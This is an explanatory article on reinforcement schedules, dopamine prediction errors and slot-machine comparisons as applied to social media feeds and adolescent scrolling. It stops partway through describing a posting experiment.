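# Variable-ratio rewards in social media feeds and adolescents' regret about scrolling

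## Reward schedules and the parts of a feed

A social media feed is a stream of posts or videos that a person scrolls through, usually on a phone. The largest platforms use algorithmic feeds, in which software selects and orders the items by predicting how the user will respond. Some items please the user and many do not, and the user doesn't know which kind comes next. For that reason people often compare feeds to slot machines, which pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. The comparison draws on laboratory research into partial reinforcement, which means rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs. Psychologists began that research with rats in the 1930s, and neuroscientists have since recorded brain cells that react when a reward is better or worse than expected. How far these findings apply to teenagers scrolling on their phones depends partly on what a feed contains.

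### One evening on a short-video app

In an invented but ordinary case, a fifteen-year-old girl is doing homework at nine in the evening when her phone buzzes with a notification, a message that an app sends while the user is doing something else. A friend has commented on a video she posted yesterday. She taps the notification and her video opens. Beside it is a like count, the number of viewers who have pressed the heart button. The count has risen from 31 at dinner to 44.

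From there she moves to the main feed. The software has already estimated, for each video in a large pool, how likely she is to watch to the end, press the heart, comment or share. It combines these estimates into a score for each video and shows the highest-scoring videos first. The estimates are based on her past behaviour (which videos she finished, which she left after a second) and on the behaviour of similar users. Because the videos are ranked by predicted response, their order is far from random, although she cannot foresee it.

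Autoplay starts the first video as soon as it fills the screen, so she never has to decide to start one. She swipes to get the next. The app loads more videos before she reaches the last, a design called infinite scroll, so the feed has no end where she might stop. After a dull stretch she drags the screen down from the top and lets go. This gesture, called pull-to-refresh, makes the app fetch a new batch after a short wait. She had meant to look for five minutes, but she puts the phone down at ten to eleven and wishes she had stopped sooner.

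Her evening contains several actions, each with its own possible reward. A swipe may bring a good video, a refresh may bring a better batch, and opening the app may bring news of likes and comments. The mix varies by platform. *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies for Social Media* associates the messaging app WeChat with frequent checking for messages, and Instagram and TikTok with chasing likes and endless browsing. The paper describes these patterns without measuring them, but they are still a good reason not to treat "using social media" as a single behaviour with a single reward.

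### The four basic schedules

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. Grain reinforces a hungry pigeon's pecking because pigeons that get grain for pecking peck more. A funny video reinforces swiping only if it leads the viewer to swipe more.

B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who developed the methods for this research, came to partial reinforcement for a practical reason. One Saturday around 1930, he was running short of the food pellets he made for his rats and asked himself why he had to reward every press of the bar. Two decades later, he and Charles Ferster studied the question on a much larger scale. Their book, *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957), draws on more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses, most of them from pigeons.

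In the experiments, a hungry pigeon stood in a closed box and pecked a plastic disc wired to a switch. When a peck met the rule in force, a tray of grain came within reach for a few seconds. Each peck also moved a pen one step across a strip of paper that advanced at a constant speed, so a steeper line meant faster pecking.

A reward schedule is the rule that determines when a response is rewarded. In a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses, while in an interval schedule it depends on the time elapsed. Either can be fixed or variable. The definitions below are Ferster and Skinner's.

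| Schedule | When the reward comes | Typical pattern in the animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | A high rate, with a short pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies at random around an average | A very high rate, kept up without regular pauses |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after a set time | Little or nothing at first, then faster and faster until the reward |
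| Variable interval | For the first response after a time that varies at random around an average | One steady, usually moderate rate |

Skinner's American Scientist article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) presented sample records of animal behavior for general readers. When rewards came ten minutes apart, a pigeon pecked very slowly after each one and sped up as the next approached. When the intervals varied around three minutes, no moment was more likely to bring a reward than another, and both a pigeon and a chimpanzee responded at a constant pace. Birds that had to peck 210 times for each reward worked fast and paused mostly just after eating. Skinner's example of a variable ratio was gambling devices, which produce "a very high rate of activity" for a slight net reward. He added that where an experimenter can measure what an animal expends on each response, animals will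 keep working at a loss.

Variable-ratio and variable-interval schedules both feel unpredictable, but only variable-ratio schedules give substantially more rewards for responding faster. A bird pecking once a second on a variable-ratio schedule averaging 100 pecks per reward would earn about 36 rewards an hour, or about 72 if it doubled its speed. On a variable-interval schedule averaging three minutes, it would earn about 20 an hour at either speed, and waiting would make its next peck more likely to be rewarded. When experimenters linked pigeons in pairs so that both birds' rewards came at matching times, the variable-ratio bird still ended up pecking faster than its variable-interval partner, so the schedule itself affected pecking speed, apart from how often food arrived.

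Two further results in the American Scientist article are relevant to a feed, which has many parts. Ferster gave a chimpanzee two switches, one for each hand. The right hand worked on a fixed ratio of about 210 responses and the left on a variable interval averaging five minutes, and each hand largely followed the pattern of its own schedule. One animal can evidently be on several schedules at once. Ferster and Skinner also lit the pigeons' disc in different colours, each with its own schedule, and the birds' pecking pattern changed with the colour. In this way, a signal that has accompanied reward can trigger the behaviour that used to earn it. This is the simplest explanation of how a buzzing phone affects someone doing homework.

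### Persistence after the rewards stop

If the experimenter disconnects the food tray, pecking declines. This decline is called extinction, and its speed depends on the bird's history of rewards. The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that behaviour rewarded only sometimes usually outlasts behaviour rewarded every time. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes the standard test. In the first phase, the subject earns rewards on a full or partial schedule. In the second, the rewards stop or shrink, and the experimenter measures how long the subject keeps trying.

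Skinner's most striking example was a pigeon with long experience of pecking 900 times per reward. In the first four and a half hours after the rewards stopped, it pecked 73,000 times, more than four pecks a second. The bird had been on a fixed ratio, so scarce rewards were enough to produce this persistence without the unpredictability that popular accounts tend to credit.

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported a human counterpart in 1939. On each trial, people guessed whether a second light would follow a first. For some it always did, and for others it did only about half the time. Once the second light stopped coming on, those who had always seen it were quicker to stop predicting it. Humphreys explained this by expectancy. As Van Fleet (1963) summarised the idea in a master's thesis, people who are rewarded irregularly learn to expect irregular reward, so they learn little from a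 few failures.

Van Fleet thought a rival explanation, discrimination, fitted the human data better. On this view, people persist longer when it is harder to tell that conditions have changed. Someone used to a reward every time notices the first failure, while someone used to long gaps cannot distinguish the end of the rewards from another gap. Hunter, at Michigan State University, ran an experiment that separates this effect from that of how often an event occurs. People predicted which of two lights would come on, and during the first 112 trials each light came on 56 times. For one group, the lights alternated in runs of mostly one or two; for the other, runs of the same light lasted from one to seven. During the last 36 trials, only the left light came on. The short-run group quickly stopped predicting the right light altogether. The long-run group predicted it less often at the start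 of this phase but gave it up slowly. Both groups had seen the right light equally often, so the pattern of its absences must account for the difference. However, participants risked nothing by guessing, and a correct guess is a mild reward.

A third explanation is that persistence should be measured in missing rewards rather than unrewarded responses. Ten unrewarded responses in a row mean ten missing rewards for an animal that used to get food every time, but only one for an animal that used to get it every tenth time. By this measure, the partially rewarded animal may not be especially persistent.

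Other explanations start from emotion. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, define frustration as the negative state that follows when an expected reward is missing, late or reduced. Frustration normally helps an animal to give up and look elsewhere. On a partial schedule, though, the animal repeatedly feels frustrated, carries on and then gets its reward, so frustration can become a cue to carry on. This account is compatible with the discrimination account, and researchers have not settled on one.

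The definition says "usually" because the effect does not always appear. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes experiments in which mice learned that a signal predicted food. When the experimenters equalised the amount of food per second of signal, the effect disappeared. Several earlier studies that reported it in mice had not used that control. One recent study that did equalise the rate still reported the effect, but its two groups of mice were already responding at different levels when the rewards stopped, which makes their declines hard to compare. The mice in all these experiments did not have to do anything to earn the food, so a missing effect there does not overturn the work on pecking or bar-pressing. It does suggest that some of what researchers attribute to uncertainty comes from a lower overall rate of reward.

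### Prediction errors and dopamine

Schedules describe what an animal does from the outside. The commonest account of what changes inside the learner is a one-line rule, a simplified form of the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the learner expects, r is the reward received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner updates V. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose the girl expects a video to be worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 (dull) to 1 (delightful), and α is 0.1. If the video is delightful, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and her expectation rises by a tenth of that, to 0.55. A dull video would lower it to 0.45.

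If every video were delightful, V, the reward she expects, would gradually rise to 1, the error would fall to zero and learning would stop. If half the videos are delightful, in no order she can detect, V stays near 0.5 and every swipe produces an error of about 0.5, positive or negative, so the rewards remain surprising however long she continues.

The same rule gets persistence wrong, however. Suppose one learner has V at 1 after constant reward, another has V at 0.5 after reward half the time, and all rewards then stop. Each unrewarded trial removes a tenth of the remaining V, so after ten trials the first learner is at about 0.35 and the second at about 0.17. If a higher expectation means more responding, the partially rewarded learner should quit first, which is the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*,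 raises a more general objection. The rule treats the absence of a reward as an event, but when rewards can come at any moment, there is no particular time at which one failed to come. If an hour is divided into shorter and shorter intervals, the number of non-rewards grows without limit while the number of rewards stays the same. Gallistel concludes that rules of this type cannot explain the facts of extinction, and that animals track rates of reward over time. The rule can at least be applied to swiping, because each swipe is a definite trial, but waiting for a comment has no such trials.

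Studies of the brain nevertheless strongly support the idea of prediction errors. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe recordings from macaques that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward came. Later work tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. A rat that already knows one signal predicts food will normally learn nothing about a second signal added to it, because the food is no surprise. When experimenters artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second signal.

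A monkey presumably still enjoys juice it expected, but these dopamine cells don't respond to the juice itself. The findings are therefore evidence against the popular idea that dopamine is pleasure, or that each good video delivers a "hit" of it. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the motivation to obtain a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. One can occur without the other, and a burst of dopamine is poor evidence of liking.

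A reward's expected value rises linearly with its probability, while its uncertainty, measured as variance, is greatest at a probability of one half. For a reward worth 1, the variance is 0.25 at one half and 0.09 at one in ten or nine in ten. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, dopamine activity tracks both expected value and uncertainty. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, treats the uncertainty signal as more like a learning rate than a prediction error. If so, even odds may keep a learner alert without making the rewards more enjoyable.

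The theory is also less settled than its popularity suggests. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many dopamine neurons do not behave like error signals, that dopamine can rise as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and that dopamine also contributes to learning without rewards. They expect researchers to either substantially improve the standard model or abandon it.

### Frequent use, habit, compulsion and addiction

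None of this shows that the fifteen-year-old is an addict, or even that she has a habit. A phone's log can show how often she uses an app, but whether the use is a habit depends on what triggers it. Habitual checking means opening an app often and automatically, in response to a cue and without a specific purpose. Laboratory researchers test for habit in animals by making the reward worthless, for instance by feeding them beforehand. According to Cesarano, an animal acting for a goal should then stop straight away, while one acting from habit should carry on until it has experienced the disappointing outcome. Habits tend to take over after long practice. A girl who opens the app at every bus stop, even on days when she finds it boring, fits the description of habitual checking, though the habit may do her no harm.

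Use is compulsive when it continues against the person's own intentions or despite harm the person recognises. Evidence for it has to include what the person intended, which time spent does not show. Two hours of scrolling are not compulsive if a teenager planned and enjoyed them, but twenty minutes in the middle of the night might be.

Addiction is a stronger claim still. It usually refers to a cluster of symptoms: difficulty controlling use, craving, withdrawal when use stops, and continued use despite harm. *Investigating the Moderating Effect of Language Attitude* notes that the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not formally recognise social media addiction, and that one common questionnaire adapts the manual's criteria for internet gaming disorder. For use that causes distress or impairment, researchers often prefer the term "problematic social media use", which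 is not a recognised diagnosis either.

People mix up these categories when they describe themselves. In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood published surveys of 1,204 American adults about Instagram. They concluded that habit drives most excessive use, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports that 18 per cent of users at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms consistent with possible addiction. The symptoms were self-reported, and such a survey cannot diagnose anyone. The users were also not teenagers; The Independent gives an average age of 44 for one group of 380. Still, the gap is wide enough to justify caution about any study that simply asks people whether they are addicted.

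Use averaged about ten and a half hours a week and ranged from none to 74. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that heavier users had stronger habits, but that frequency alone did not determine the risk of addiction. The remedies for habit and addiction also differ. For habits, Anderson and Wood favoured removing triggers over relying on willpower, for example by reducing notifications.

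## How far a feed resembles a slot machine

A modern slot machine is a computer, and its spinning reels only display the result. A chip inside it runs through numbers continuously, at about a thousand a second according to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019). When the player presses the button, the machine takes the current number and stops the reels on the matching symbols. Each play has the same chance of winning, regardless of earlier results or how much the player has practiced.

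### Fast play and the "zone"

In *Digital Gambling* (2005), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reported on fieldwork among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Manufacturers usually offered Nevada casinos a choice of payback rates between 88 and 97 per cent. With such a thin margin on each bet, the casino's income depended heavily on how fast people played. Someone pulling a handle plays about 300 games an hour. Pressing a button doubles that, and experienced gamblers reach 900 hands an hour, or one every four seconds. Multiline machines take bets on several lines at once, so a five-cent game with five coins on each of nine lines costs $2.25 a go. At 600 games an hour and a payback rate of 90 per cent, a player would stake $1,350 an hour and lose about $135 of it.

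Designers of gambling machines removed interruptions to increase what the industry called "time on device". Machines accepted banknotes and kept winnings as credits, so players didn't have to feed in coins or stop to collect them. One company's video poker dealt faster when the player sped up.

Gamblers told Schüll about a state they called the zone, in which they lost track of time, money and their own bodies. One woman went in at eight, planning to leave around midnight, and the next thing she noticed was the sun coming up. Another said, "It's not about winning; it's about continuing to play." Even a big win could be unwelcome, because waiting for the payout interrupted their play. Some Australian poker machines had an AutoPlay button that let the game play itself, and players in South Carolina got the same result by jamming a toothpick into the play button. These accounts come from interviews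 with adult gamblers and don't show how common such absorption is.

### False wins and near misses

On a multiline slot machine, a player can win on one line and still lose money on the spin. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* describes a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays winning sounds and animations. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. According to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, people who bet on every line get more of these than real wins. Novices' skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweat, rises as much after a disguised loss as after a real win.

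The sounds contribute to the mistake. Players usually pause briefly after a win before they spin again. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave disguised losses a negative sound, and players' pauses after them became more like those after ordinary losses.

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would pay. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the owner. The idea is still common. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, for example, repeats the claim that near misses prolong play most when they occur on 30 per cent of spins.

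That figure comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare. Players saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins, until wins and near misses both stopped. The three groups then played about 6, 10 and 7 more spins on average. Pisklak and colleagues point out that the spread within each group was larger than its average, and that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. Another much-cited experiment by Côté and colleagues put a near miss before every win during the first phase, so a near miss meant a 75 per cent chance of winning next time, which is never true in a casino. Attempts to repeat the main findings have mostly failed, and an analysis of 36 people's play at real electronic roulette terminals found no near-miss effect.

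Pisklak and colleagues also had pigeons peck for food on a simulated slot machine that paid out one time in five. They then replaced every win with either a near miss or a less win-like pattern and counted pecks. In one version the birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 without; in another they averaged 678 with and 573 without. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Of 296 psychology students who played a similar game for small sums, 178 carried on long enough for the wins to stop, and near misses made no reliable difference to how long they continued. The students' game was unusually generous, since a five-cent play won 40 cents one time in five. A third experiment suggested that this kind of test may be poor at detecting such effects. Near misses excite people, but the evidence that they make people play longer is weak, so it matters little that a feed has no obvious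 equivalent.

Speed may matter more. *The irrelevancy of game-type* argues that gambling causes more problems when people can bet again sooner, whatever the game. On that view, a weekly lottery and a slot machine differ mainly in how often they offer a chance to win. In a feed of fifteen-second videos, a viewer who watches every video to the end gets 240 chances an hour to find a good one, which is fewer chances than a slot machine offers. A viewer who skips the dull ones gets more than 240.

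### How the comparison reached phones

People compared digital products with slot machines before today's video feeds existed. In TechRadar's *Email addiction*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argued that email and slot machines train habits in the same way. The technology writer Andrew Chen recommended that people building web applications use the same method, with messages, compliments and new content as the rewards.

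Nir Eyal, a consultant to technology companies, popularized the idea. In 2012, on his blog Nir and Far, he attributed the pull of social media and email to a "variable schedule of rewards" and credited Skinner with the discovery. He wrote that Skinner's mice pressed compulsively for random treats, although Skinner's best-known subjects were rats and pigeons. *Hooked*, his 2014 book with Hoover, sets out a cycle of four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment by the user. In an excerpt on the website Farnam Street, a woman called Barbra visits the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a mixture of relevant and irrelevant pictures keeps her scrolling for 45 minutes. Her story illustrates what the theory predicts but provides no evidence for it.

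Eyal meant the book to help companies build healthy habits and later gave an exercise app as an example. He also had gambling in mind. In strategy+business' *Nir Eyal's Required Reading*, he listed Schüll's 2012 book on Las Vegas, *Addiction by Design*, among his influences.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, used the same idea as a warning. In his May 2016 essay, *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*, he wrote that several billion people had a slot machine in their pocket. Fortune (2016) judged what he described a bigger scandal than the current dispute over Facebook's trending news, though far fewer people noticed it. Harris compared checking notifications, refreshing email, scrolling Instagram and swiping through faces on a dating app to playing a slot machine. He also cited Schüll, so the best-known versions of the comparison share much of their evidence, which came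 from casinos and animal laboratories. His main figure for phones was 150 checks a day. Eyal and Hoover attributed that number to industry insiders and also cited a 2011 university study that found 34.

Harris later put the claim more strongly, telling British MPs that "it is the randomness that creates the addiction" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). In the same answer he described a different mechanism, the removal of stopping cues. A drinker who reaches the bottom of a glass of water has to decide whether to have more, whereas an endless feed never prompts that decision.

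Aza Raskin, who devised infinite scroll in 2006, uses nearly the same image. He told NPR in April 2026 that it works like a wine glass that refills while the drinker isn't looking. Raskin had promoted it to companies as a more efficient interface and says he failed to see how their incentives would shape its use. Sawant (2019) reported his estimate that infinite scroll wastes 200,000 human lifetimes every day. At 70 years to a lifetime, that would require everyone on Earth to scroll for about 16 hours a day. Masters of Scale's *I regret it* gives a later estimate of half a million lifetimes a month. This is at least possible, since it comes to about two hours a day for five billion people, but it counts all those hours as wasted.

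Randomness and the lack of a stopping point are separate explanations, because a feed can have either one without the other. For example, a feed that stopped after 20 videos could still be unpredictable in how good each video was.

### Swiping is closer to a ratio schedule, checking to an interval schedule

The rewards for swiping and checking, which Harris lists together, arrive by different rules. A slot machine has the same chance of paying out on every play. Researchers call this a random-ratio schedule, which is closely related to the variable-ratio schedule. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* gives the example of a 5 per cent chance of reward per response, or an average of one reward every 20 responses.

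Swiping through videos fits a ratio schedule fairly well. On the large Chinese platform described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a finished video replays until the user swipes, so nothing new comes without a response, and more responses bring more videos. The fit is looser in how long the reward lasts. A pigeon eats for a few seconds and returns to pecking, whereas a good video may hold the viewer for a minute. People therefore probably swipe fastest when the videos are bad, and a high response rate, the usual mark of a ratio schedule, would be a poor measure of how strongly a feed holds them.

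Likes and messages depend on other people, who send them whether or not the user is looking. Suppose comments on a girl's video arrive at random, one every half hour on average. The chance that at least one is waiting t minutes after her last check is

1 − e^(−t/30)

which comes to 3 per cent after one minute, 63 per cent after half an hour and 98 per cent after two hours. If she checks every minute for an hour, she'll find two comments on average, the same number she would find by checking once at the end. This is close to a variable-interval schedule. It differs in that the laboratory timer usually holds one reward and waits for the animal to collect it, while comments go on piling up. Waiting costs her nothing except delay.

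Rats, like pigeons, respond more slowly on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, even when food arrives equally often. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, tested whether this is because interval schedules reward waiting. They put some rats on an altered interval schedule that removed the advantage of pausing between lever presses. These rats pressed faster than those on an ordinary interval schedule, so the reward for waiting explains at least part of the slower pace.

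According to *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, people's responding follows interval schedules less clearly than rats' does, unless the person is also busy with another task. Checking a phone during homework might be such a case, though pressing a key in a laboratory is very different from looking for a friend's reply.

In a popular account, Stafford called both email and slot machines variable-interval, which is right for email but wrong for slot machines. Eyal noticed that the urge to check email fades once every message is open, as expected on an interval schedule, because checking again right away seldom turns up anything new. A slot machine, by contrast, is as likely to pay immediately after a win as at any other time. If checking follows an interval schedule, people should check at a slow, steady rate through the day. Rapid, unbroken checking, like a slot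 player's play, would need another explanation.

The remedy depends on whether rewards follow an interval schedule or a ratio schedule. Harris proposed delivering messages at set times that users choose. That would turn a variable interval into a fixed one, on which animals respond little until the reward is nearly due. It would not change the odds that the next swipe brings a reward.

How closely pulling down to refresh resembles a ratio schedule depends on the feed. In a list of friends' posts, a pull brings something new only if a friend has posted since the last pull. An algorithmic feed with a vast pool of videos can show a fresh batch on every pull, so refreshing it works more like a ratio schedule.

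### What a run of dull videos reveals

If one video in five is rewarding, independently of the others, the chance that the next ten are all dull is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A regular user will often meet such runs, so one of them is weak evidence that the feed has got worse. If nine videos in ten are rewarding, the chance of three dull ones in a row is 0.1^3, or 0.1 per cent, so such a run is a clear sign that something has changed.

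A viewer might start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the feed has no good videos left. On the feed where one video in five is good, ten dull videos in a row raise that chance to about 33 per cent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. On the feed where nine in ten are good, just three dull videos raise it to about 98 per cent. This illustrates the discrimination account of persistence, which holds that it is harder to notice that rewards have stopped when they were scarce to begin with.

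Failing to notice that a feed has run out of good videos could explain a few wasted minutes, but hardly a whole evening of scrolling. Even on the one-in-five feed, 31 dull videos in a row would be as unlikely as three in a row on the better feed. At four seconds each, a viewer would get through all 31 in about two minutes.

A long session is easier to explain if good videos don't become rarer as it goes on. On the one-in-five feed, the next video has a 20 per cent chance of being good whether it follows ten dull ones, a very good one, or an hour of scrolling. If a swipe was worth making at nine o'clock, the feed gives no reason to think that the next one is worth less at half past ten. The reason to stop has to come from outside the feed, such as tiredness or unfinished homework. Real feeds are less predictable, because similar videos may come in clusters and the software can react when a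 viewer skips several in a row, whereas a slot machine doesn't adjust its odds when a player seems bored.

### Where the comparison fails

The clearest difference is money. Slot players pay for every spin and, over time, nearly always lose, whereas a teenager scrolling through videos stakes no money and can't run up a gambling debt. These losses make slot machines more harmful, so evidence of their harm doesn't apply directly to feeds. The difference matters less for explaining why people keep going, since the gamblers Schüll interviewed valued money largely as a means of playing longer. But gamblers have to stop when their credit runs out, and a feed has no such limit, which makes it easier to continue.

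A slot machine also pays only in money, so the player can compare each payout with the bet. A feed may show a joke, a friend's news or a useful recipe, and many videos are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The user places no bet to compare a mediocre video with, so a feed has no exact equivalent of a loss disguised as a win. The line between "rewarding" and "dull" in the worked example was a simplification.

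In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Manuali (2025) names four features that gambling and addictive video games share: scores or other numbers, uncertain rewards, short waits for those rewards, and striking sights and sounds. He argues that each probably makes an activity more addictive, though none is necessary or sufficient for addiction. He bases this argument on existing research and did not test any feed. Manuali also observes that gamblers seek "the zone", a state of absorption, because a machine produces it reliably. If scrolling produces a similar state, part of its attraction may be that it does so reliably, which fits poorly with Harris's claim that randomness creates the addiction.

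Ranking is the most important difference. A slot machine pays out at random, at a rate set by its payout table, and uses no information about the player. A recommender system is designed to show each viewer videos they will watch, and so to make rewarding videos more frequent. The better it does this, the less the feed resembles a slot machine. A feed where nine videos in ten are good is more predictable than one where half are, yet few people would expect viewers to leave it sooner. If better ranking lengthens sessions, the quality of the videos may explain this better than their unpredictability.

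Casinos have also gone some way toward adjusting rewards. Schüll met designers who matched payout patterns to different types of player, and an entrepreneur who planned to lower a machine's payout rate as its jackpot grew. Their aim was to keep people playing while paying out less, whereas a platform gains nothing directly by withholding a good video.

### Design or by-product

A feed could be unpredictable by design, or because software cannot predict perfectly what a person will like. Much of the unpredictability clearly has the second cause, since a system that has to learn a person's tastes will sometimes guess wrong. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used real users' data and automated accounts to estimate how often TikTok chose a video to suit a known interest. For real users, the estimate was 30 to 50 per cent of their first thousand videos. The rest included exploration,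 in which the software shows videos on other subjects to learn about the user. A later audit, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), found values at the lower end of that range, but also found that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce as the platform changes. Neither study measured enjoyment, and a video on a favourite subject can still be dull.

Harris accepts a version of this in his 2016 essay, where he concedes that some slot machines "emerge by accident" and gives email as the example, since nobody profits when people check an empty inbox. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* makes the stronger claim that no direct evidence shows that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and that showing it would require design information the platforms have not made public.

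The evidence of intent is better for particular features. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that behaviourist research had inspired its algorithms. Harris told PBS that Twitter waited two or three seconds before showing the number of new notifications, and that the delay built anticipation as a slot machine does. But he observed the delay as a user, and ordinary loading could look the same. Company documents released in the American lawsuits are better evidence of what designers intended.

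Those who see design at work have a stronger argument than pointing to individual features. A company can be responsible for randomness it didn't program. The Chinese platform's recommender exists to maximise use of the app. If a certain mixture of good and dull videos keeps people watching longest, a system trained on viewing time may settle on that mixture without any engineer choosing it, but the company still chose the target. Harris made this point to the MPs when he said Facebook sets the "dial" for how compelling its feed is.

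The strongest counterargument is that dull videos hurt the platform, because each one gives the viewer a chance to leave. On this view, a system that maximised viewing time would remove dull videos if it could recognise them in advance, and those that remain are its mistakes. Both arguments are plausible, and an experiment could test them by showing two groups the same videos, with the good ones in every fifth place for one group and scattered at random for the other. If the random order kept people watching longer, unpredictability itself would be part of the reason, and training a system on viewing time could favour preserving it.

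## What posting records show about likes as rewards

A public post leaves a record of when it went up and how many likes it received. If likes are rewards, they should affect how soon the person posts again, and researchers can check this in the records of thousands of people. Scrolling leaves no such public record, so the largest tests of reward learning on social media concern posting. A like count also puts an exact number on other people's approval, which is usually vague offline. *Old Strategies, New Environments* (2025), a review, suggests that this exactness may change how people learn from approval.

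### Why more likes should shorten the wait

The model behind much of this work was first used to explain how fast animals choose to press levers. Pressing fast is tiring, but pressing slowly delays the next reward. When rewards are plentiful, an animal loses more reward by waiting, so it should work faster. Yael Niv and colleagues suggested that the slowly changing background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward. (Brief bursts of dopamine are a separate signal that tracks prediction errors.) *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a drug study that fits the idea. People responded faster in a task when their average reward was higher, and the link was stronger in those who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, than in those who had taken a placebo.

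Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, applied the theory to the time between posts. In their model, the prediction error after each post is

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

R is the number of likes, and τ is the time since the previous post, in days. C sets how much effort posting takes, and dividing it by τ makes posts in quick succession more tiring. R̄ is the person's running estimate of their average reward per day, after subtracting effort. Multiplying R̄ by τ gives the reward the person could have expected in that time, which is what they give up by waiting.

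Suppose a girl's C is 40. The table shows her two costs, counted in likes, for different waits.

| Wait in days | Effort | Cost of waiting at 10 likes a day | Total | Cost of waiting at 40 likes a day | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 80 | 5 | 85 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 160 | 170 |

If she averages 10 likes a day after subtracting the effort of posting, her best wait between posts is two days. If she averages 40, it is one day. In general, the best wait is √(C/R̄), so it halves when the average rate quadruples. A post every two days that brings 40 likes and takes effort equal to 20 likes nets 10 a day. A daily post that brings 80 likes and takes effort equal to 40 nets 40 a day. If her likes per post double, she should post twice as often.

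She has to learn her average from experience. Suppose that after her usual two days a post gets 52 likes instead of 40. The prediction error is 52 − 20 − 20 = 12. With a learning rate of 0.01, her estimate rises from 10 to 10.12 likes a day, and the optimal wait between posts shortens by about 17 minutes. It would take a long run of popular posts to change her wait much.

In the model, waits between posts vary at random, and people drift towards the lengths that have worked well, without needing to calculate the best one. When a post does better than expected, later waits tend to shorten if the wait before it was shorter than the previous one, and to lengthen if it was longer.

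### A million posts

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over a million posts by more than 4,000 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014, with an average of 418 posts each. The rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The records were anonymous, so the users' ages are unknown.

The rival model assumed that each person posted at a constant average rate, regardless of likes. The researchers compared the two models for each user on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant a tie, and penalized the more complicated model. Reward learning averaged 0.70 on Instagram and 0.77 on the forums, and it described about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than the rival model did. When a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low, waits between posts were about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours)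 shorter on Instagram and between 8 and 18 per cent shorter on the forums.

Likes affected some users much more than others. The researchers sorted users into four groups by their fitted parameters, and in one group likes made so little difference that the constant-rate model fit clearly better. Each like also seemed to matter less to Instagram users with many followers.

The 18 per cent figure should be interpreted with some care because the estimated reward rate depends on the wait between posts as well as on likes, so an unusually long gap lowers it. Someone who posts in busy and quiet spells for reasons unrelated to likes could therefore show part of the same pattern. Lindström and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They found that past likes improve predictions of the next wait in all four datasets, even when the predictions already use past waits. Something else could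 still drive both likes and posting. For instance, someone on a good holiday might take better pictures and post more of them.

*Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* gives this difficulty with cause and effect as the reason for adding an experiment. The researchers recruited 176 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for a 25-minute session on an imitation of Instagram. Participants could post memes whenever they wanted and saw likes that supposedly came from other users. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order of the halves varied between participants.

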